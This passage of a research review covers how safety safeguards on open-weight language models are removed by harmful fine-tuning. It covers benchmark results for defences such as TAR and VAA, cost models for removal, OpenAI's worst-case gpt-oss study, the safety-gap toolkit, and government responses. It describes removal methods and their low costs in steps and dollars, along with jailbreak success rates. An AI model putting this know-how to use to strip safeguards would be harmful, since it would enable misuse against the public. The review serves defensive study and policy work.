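TamperTest covers the missing half by measuring knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed attack each model for 500 steps and test it every 100 steps. At each test, they calculate

resistance = (1 − WMDP biology accuracy) × general ability

where general ability is the average score on three ordinary tests. The final figure, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve, scaled so that it works out as an average over the run. They multiply before averaging so that a model has to be safe and capable at the same time. If they averaged safety and ability separately, a model could do well by being safe only while it was broken.

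Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with no added defence, scored highest of the eleven models, at 0.358. Among the Llama models with 8 billion parameters, latent adversarial training scored 0.321, no defence 0.316 and circuit breaking 0.297. The tests had only 100 questions each, so these differences mean little. The undefended Llama model was also a newer release than the defended ones.

TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 elsewhere in the paper. Its average safety of 0.917 would have ranked it first for safety on a test that recorded only the WMDP score, but its average ability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 corresponds to a WMDP accuracy of about 8%, far below the level expected from guessing. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers to questions of any kind, as Qi and colleagues had seen when they asked their TAR model about enzymes and duck eggs.

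A model scores better on this metric if it knew little biology to begin with, whether or not anyone tried to protect it. The metric is therefore a better measure of how dangerous a model becomes under attack than of how well a defence works. Dahlgren and Muhamed suspect that Phi-3's score is due to its training data, much of which was synthetic text.

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether six defences hold up when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied each defence to four models and fine-tuned each defended model for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, measuring harmfulness and ability 21 times per run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.372 on TamperBench's 0-to-1 scale. In most runs, harmfulness rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended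 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

These tests left out SEAM but included CTRAP, which is also designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model. In one CTRAP run, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attack weakened the model somewhat without destroying it.

One defence, VAA, survived on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, and concentrates on the refusals that are easiest to lose. The defended Zephyr's harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate, but it scored only 0.425 for general ability at release, compared with 0.664 for the original. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness reached 0.363 despite VAA, and the model lost almost half of its ability. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, the practice that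 had made RepNoise look better than it was, and they say they cannot tell whether VAA would withstand a longer attack. VAA still had the best result of any defence in their tests.

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning also gave way to tampering that involves no training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

### Thousands of examples, hundreds of steps

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues published a paper comparing developers' claims about their defences with outsiders' findings. Papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, even when they were designed to resist tampering. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The paper's 22 authors include Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on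 TAR, and Peter Henderson, who had helped to break it, so people from both sides of the 2024 dispute now agree on this description.

Part of the gap may come from the units. One step usually processes several examples, so with eight to a batch,

4,000 examples ÷ 8 = 500 steps

and a developer who reports thousands of examples may mean the same as a tester who reports hundreds of steps. But the units cannot explain everything. The first TAR paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps, not examples, and TAR lasted for about a hundred in the 2026 tests at most learning rates.

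Most of the difference probably comes from who chooses the attack. Developers choose a set of attacks while they are building the defence, and keep the version that does best against it. An attacker chooses later, with access to the finished model. Zloczower and colleagues found that each of the fifteen defences assumes a limited kind of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, running the defence training for much longer, or building the defence into pretraining. They also accept that there may be basic limits to what anyone can remove from a finished model.

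### Defences from the second half of 2026

Several later methods have narrower aims. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) describes BECON, a defence that did well against attacks with a range of settings. Harmfulness still rose under longer or more aggressive fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it", a much more modest claim than TAR's developers had made two years earlier.

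*Gradient Immunity* (2026) avoids the hardest part of the problem by having the developer release most of the weights openly but protect a small part that matters for safety, for example by encrypting it. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who delete, replace or get around the protected part, on the grounds that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who releases all the weights in the usual way loses this protection.

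*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a method meant to stop a model from later learning a chosen skill, even from clean data that the developer has never seen. Such a method would be a useful addition to filtering.

The most unusual of these proposals, *Fool's Gold* (2026), trains a model to give convincing but wrong answers to dangerous requests after an attacker removes its refusals. This behaviour stays mostly dormant until then. In tests on eight models, 51% to 90% of the answers to such requests after the attack contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models attacked the same way. An attacker who could not check the answers might waste time and materials on them. But a persistent attacker could still get a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests tested on one model, and for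 considerably more on some others. The paper states that the method is no "universal barrier", and its tests assumed that the attacker had no independent source of correct information.

All the figures for these four defences come from their developers. Other researchers are looking for defences with a mathematical guarantee, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), nobody has yet demonstrated one on a model as large as the leading ones.

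## What removal costs, and what developers and governments did

If a safeguard only slows attackers down, its value depends on how much the delay costs them. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, the 2026 essay on biological misuse, estimates a computing cost of about $200 for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 7-billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps. Casper said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps at best, which would cost about $4 at the same rate of two cents a step.

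### A model of the cost

Attackers can also wait. Computing gets cheaper, so a removal that costs too much today may be affordable in a few years. Suppose an attacker has a budget B, costs fall by a factor r each year, and the safeguard has to hold for t years. Then removing it today must cost at least

C_today = B × rᵗ

The essay sets B at $10,000 and t at three years, to allow time for other defences. It uses two values of r, taken from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year. Better training methods also cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about 3 times a year, and the two effects together make 4.2. Over three years,

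$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The $200 attack is too cheap by a factor of about 140 in the first case and 3,700 in the second.

Larger models cost more to fine-tune, which might make up the difference. The essay assumes that the cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the cost at a reference size N₀, in this case $200 at 7 billion. The exponent k describes how steeply the cost rises with size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2. For a 70-billion-parameter model and the slower fall in costs,

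10ᵏ = 27,440 ÷ 200 ≈ 137, so k ≈ 2.1

Each fine-tuning step on such a model takes about ten times as much computation as on a 7-billion-parameter one. The remaining factor of 13.7 has to come from additional steps, so the safeguard would have to withstand about 137,000 steps, compared with the 10,000 used on the filtered models.

The same calculation gives the value of k needed for other starting costs, sizes and rates:

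| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, costs fall 1.4× a year | 70 billion, 4.2× a year | 700 billion, 1.4× a year | 700 billion, 4.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A modest improvement in safeguards might be enough for the largest models. But according to the essay, k may well be below 1 for many safeguards, because larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at working out missing knowledge from related material.

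Even a perfect safeguard can't stop someone who can afford to train an equivalent model from scratch, and the cost of doing so is falling too. The essay puts the original training cost of the DNA model Evo 2 at about $10 million. That cost would drop below $100,000 within four years at the faster rate, but only after more than a decade at the slower one. The faster rate may overstate how quickly fine-tuning attacks get cheaper, since its threefold yearly gain from better methods comes from studies of training whole models.

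### How far to trust the $200

The $200 covers only computing. It leaves out failed attempts, the time of someone who can fine-tune a model, and collecting data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the greater obstacle. Someone planning a biological attack also has to pay for laboratory work, which may cost far more than fine-tuning. But according to the essay, people who can afford the laboratory work may not be deterred by a $10,000 computing bill.

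The estimate also relies on a proxy, because O'Brien and colleagues measured recovery with multiple-choice questions. Restoring knowledge that an attacker can use in practice could take more than 10,000 steps.

Other tests suggest that removal costs much less. Rosati and colleagues' attack on the strongly filtered model took only about 126 steps, although they probably used easier questions. If their steps cost about the same, the attack cost $2.50, and a 70-billion-parameter model would need a k of about 4 to meet the lower target. Wei and colleagues also undid filtering in Evo 2 with a 50-step attack that took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

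Attackers' lack of skill also used to protect models. Many people who might misuse a model cannot prepare the data, run the training or notice when it goes wrong, but AI agents can increasingly do this for them. GovAI lists help with removing safeguards from open-weight biological models among the ways AI changes biological risk. According to the essay, an attacker with such help pays little more than the computing bill. The helper can be any capable model, so the target model's safeguards do not prevent it from helping.

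The least certain number is k. The essay's author knew of no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Glarou and Jaggi's results allow a rough estimate, although they cover only medical text and models with at most a billion parameters. With filtering alone, an attacker needed about the same amount of text even when the model was nine times larger. Computation is proportional to the amount of text times the number of parameters, so k was about 1. At that rate, the $200 attack would cost $2,000 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

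Their own method, which also trains the model against the removed documents, scaled better. Its advantage over filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times over the same range of sizes, which gives

k ≈ 1 + log(20 ÷ 3) ÷ log 9 ≈ 1.9

This is close to the 2.1 that the lower target requires. But the attack took very little compute to begin with, because the attacker needed only about two million tokens even for the largest model. If the trend continued to 70 billion parameters, the attack would still take only about 34 exaFLOPs, which would cost less than $200 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues reported.

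### What small costs can prevent

Even a low price for removing safeguards may prevent casual misuse. Someone who asks a model for help with a fraud and is refused would probably not rent a graphics processor to get an answer. A small cost also matters when a user would weaken the model only by accident.

This argument is strongest when each person has to remove the safeguard alone. If one person publishes an altered copy and n people use it, the cost per person is C/n. A thousand users would reduce even the $27,000 target to $27 each. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. A casual user only has to download one. Sharing the cost this way probably weakens filtering less, because far more people want a chatbot that never refuses than one retrained on papers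 about pathogens.

Safeguards can be removed cheaply even from a very large model. GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), has 753 billion parameters (noze, *GLM-5.3*). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) puts it at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Undoing data filtering on a model this large would cost about $21,500 if the cost rose in proportion to model size.

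Many attackers would not need to spend $1,200 on removing the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the comparison, but removal is clearly a small part of an attacker's costs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, nearly as much as removing the safeguards.

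### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove its safeguards and tried to measure what they would gain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. Their hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least $1 million on computing (5,000 times the essay's $200), but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

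The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Afterwards it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser, and the hacking version trained on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

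Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model outscored human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the team's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the existing open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

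Training for hacking achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from poor use of time, misuse of tools or stopping too soon, not from a lack of security knowledge.

The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

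The study also showed that a partial filter may achieve very little. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological text from the open model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. The team expected OpenAI's closed model o4-mini to do better in biology because OpenAI had not halved its biology data in the same way. But once the team had removed o4-mini's refusals too, the two models did about equally well.

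A more determined attacker might have got further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they did not try restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, they compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open-weight models they had not retrained. This underestimates the worst those models could do and makes the added risk of gpt-oss look larger than it was.

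Judging a release by the risk it adds has a more basic problem. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release passes the test, but the small increases can add up to a dangerous level of risk. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods. They give the example of training that prevents users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, citing TAR and Henderson's self-destructing models. OpenAI thus treated tamper resistance as a subject for future research and did not claim that gpt-oss had it.

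### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made a cheaper test that outsiders can run on any open-weight model. They multiply how much a model knows by how often it cooperates:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × share of harmful requests answered

The safety gap is this figure after safeguards are removed minus the figure before. For example, a model that scores 70% on WMDP and answers 10% of harmful requests has a capability of 0.07. If it still scores 70% after tampering but answers 95% of harmful requests, the figure rises to 0.67, and the gap is 0.60.

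The team used 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to measure cooperation. A language model wrote the questions, and the team did not publish any answers. For WMDP, the team scored the answer letter to which a model gave the highest probability, so that refusing to answer would not lower its score.

Researchers removed safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. One method was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and another required no training. Removing safeguards exposed more harmful capability in larger models, because small models know little even when they will answer anything. Attackers therefore have more incentive to remove safeguards from larger models, and might still do so even if removal also costs more.

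The measure is approximate. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP, so a model that has no relevant knowledge but complies with every request gets 0.25. The toolkit also uses different questions to measure knowledge and cooperation, so it does not check whether the answers to harmful requests are correct. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

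By mid-2025, Meta had said that it assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but had given no methods or results. Alibaba had reported that Qwen-2.5 seldom complied with requests about subjects such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that any of the three had tested a model after removing its safeguards. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without comparable evaluations.

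### Delaying or withholding the weights

In 2026, some developers tried to reduce the risk of misuse by controlling access to the weights. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that when Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, it first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay gives defenders a short head start but has no effect once the weights are out. By 2 September, users had downloaded the main model about 94,000 times and a smaller version about 441,000 times, by noze's figures.

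*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a commentary on US policy, notes that Meta, long the strongest advocate of open weights among leading Western companies, kept its most capable model closed. Keeping the weights closed protects them from tampering, but users lose the benefits of having them.

### Official views in 2025 and 2026

Several official documents treat safeguards on open-weight models as removable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that people can remove safeguards after release and that the developer's loss of control is permanent. According to Özcan and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led review, warned that future open-weight models would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

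Government institutes have also started measuring what particular open-weight models can do. In July 2026, the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In September, the US centre assessed GLM-5.3 and found it more capable at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. Such assessments can warn defenders, but they do not make safeguards harder to remove.

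The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee published their report on Chinese models on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The chairmen worry most that American companies are coming to depend on these models, which are cheap and easy to customise. They argue that models are harder to remove from an economy than telecoms equipment, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. They also say that the low cost of removing safeguards adds to the danger as the models get better at hacking.

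*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, evaluating these models systematically and recording which models a product contains. None of the listed recommendations would require safeguards that are harder to remove. The report also calls for an American open-weight programme, which would face the same problem of removable safeguards. Banning Chinese models from federal work would reduce dependence on them but would not stop an attacker from downloading one.

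*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares policy in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and finds no commonly adopted rules for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some cases, weights available only to verified users. They acknowledge the criticisms of tamper-resistant methods but think it "far too early to dismiss their efficacy", and want developers to invest more in them.

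*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes four levels of possible US intervention against biological misuse. Most would apply only if the government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. Its author would prefer safeguards to become robust enough to make these measures unnecessary.

### How long a delay has to last

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time even without durable safeguards. Epoch AI found that in general ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking was longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

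A head start of a few months can help defenders. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks, about five months before Fasano and colleagues published their analysis of GLM-5.3. Anthropic restricted access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By the time of the analysis, GLM-5.3 was almost as capable. Vonk reports that on one test of building attacks from known flaws, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

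A durable safeguard on the open-weight model could extend this head start. Six more months would be a much easier target than the three years in *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, because costs have less time to fall. To stay above a $10,000 budget for that long, removal today would have to cost

$10,000 × 1.4^0.5 ≈ $12,000

or, at the faster rate,

$10,000 × 4.2^0.5 ≈ $20,000

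Even these amounts are 60 to 100 times the $200 estimated for the filtered models. Every developer of a comparable open-weight model would also have to adopt the safeguard, because an attacker can use whichever model is easiest to alter. The extra time a safeguard provides ends when somebody releases an equally capable model without one.
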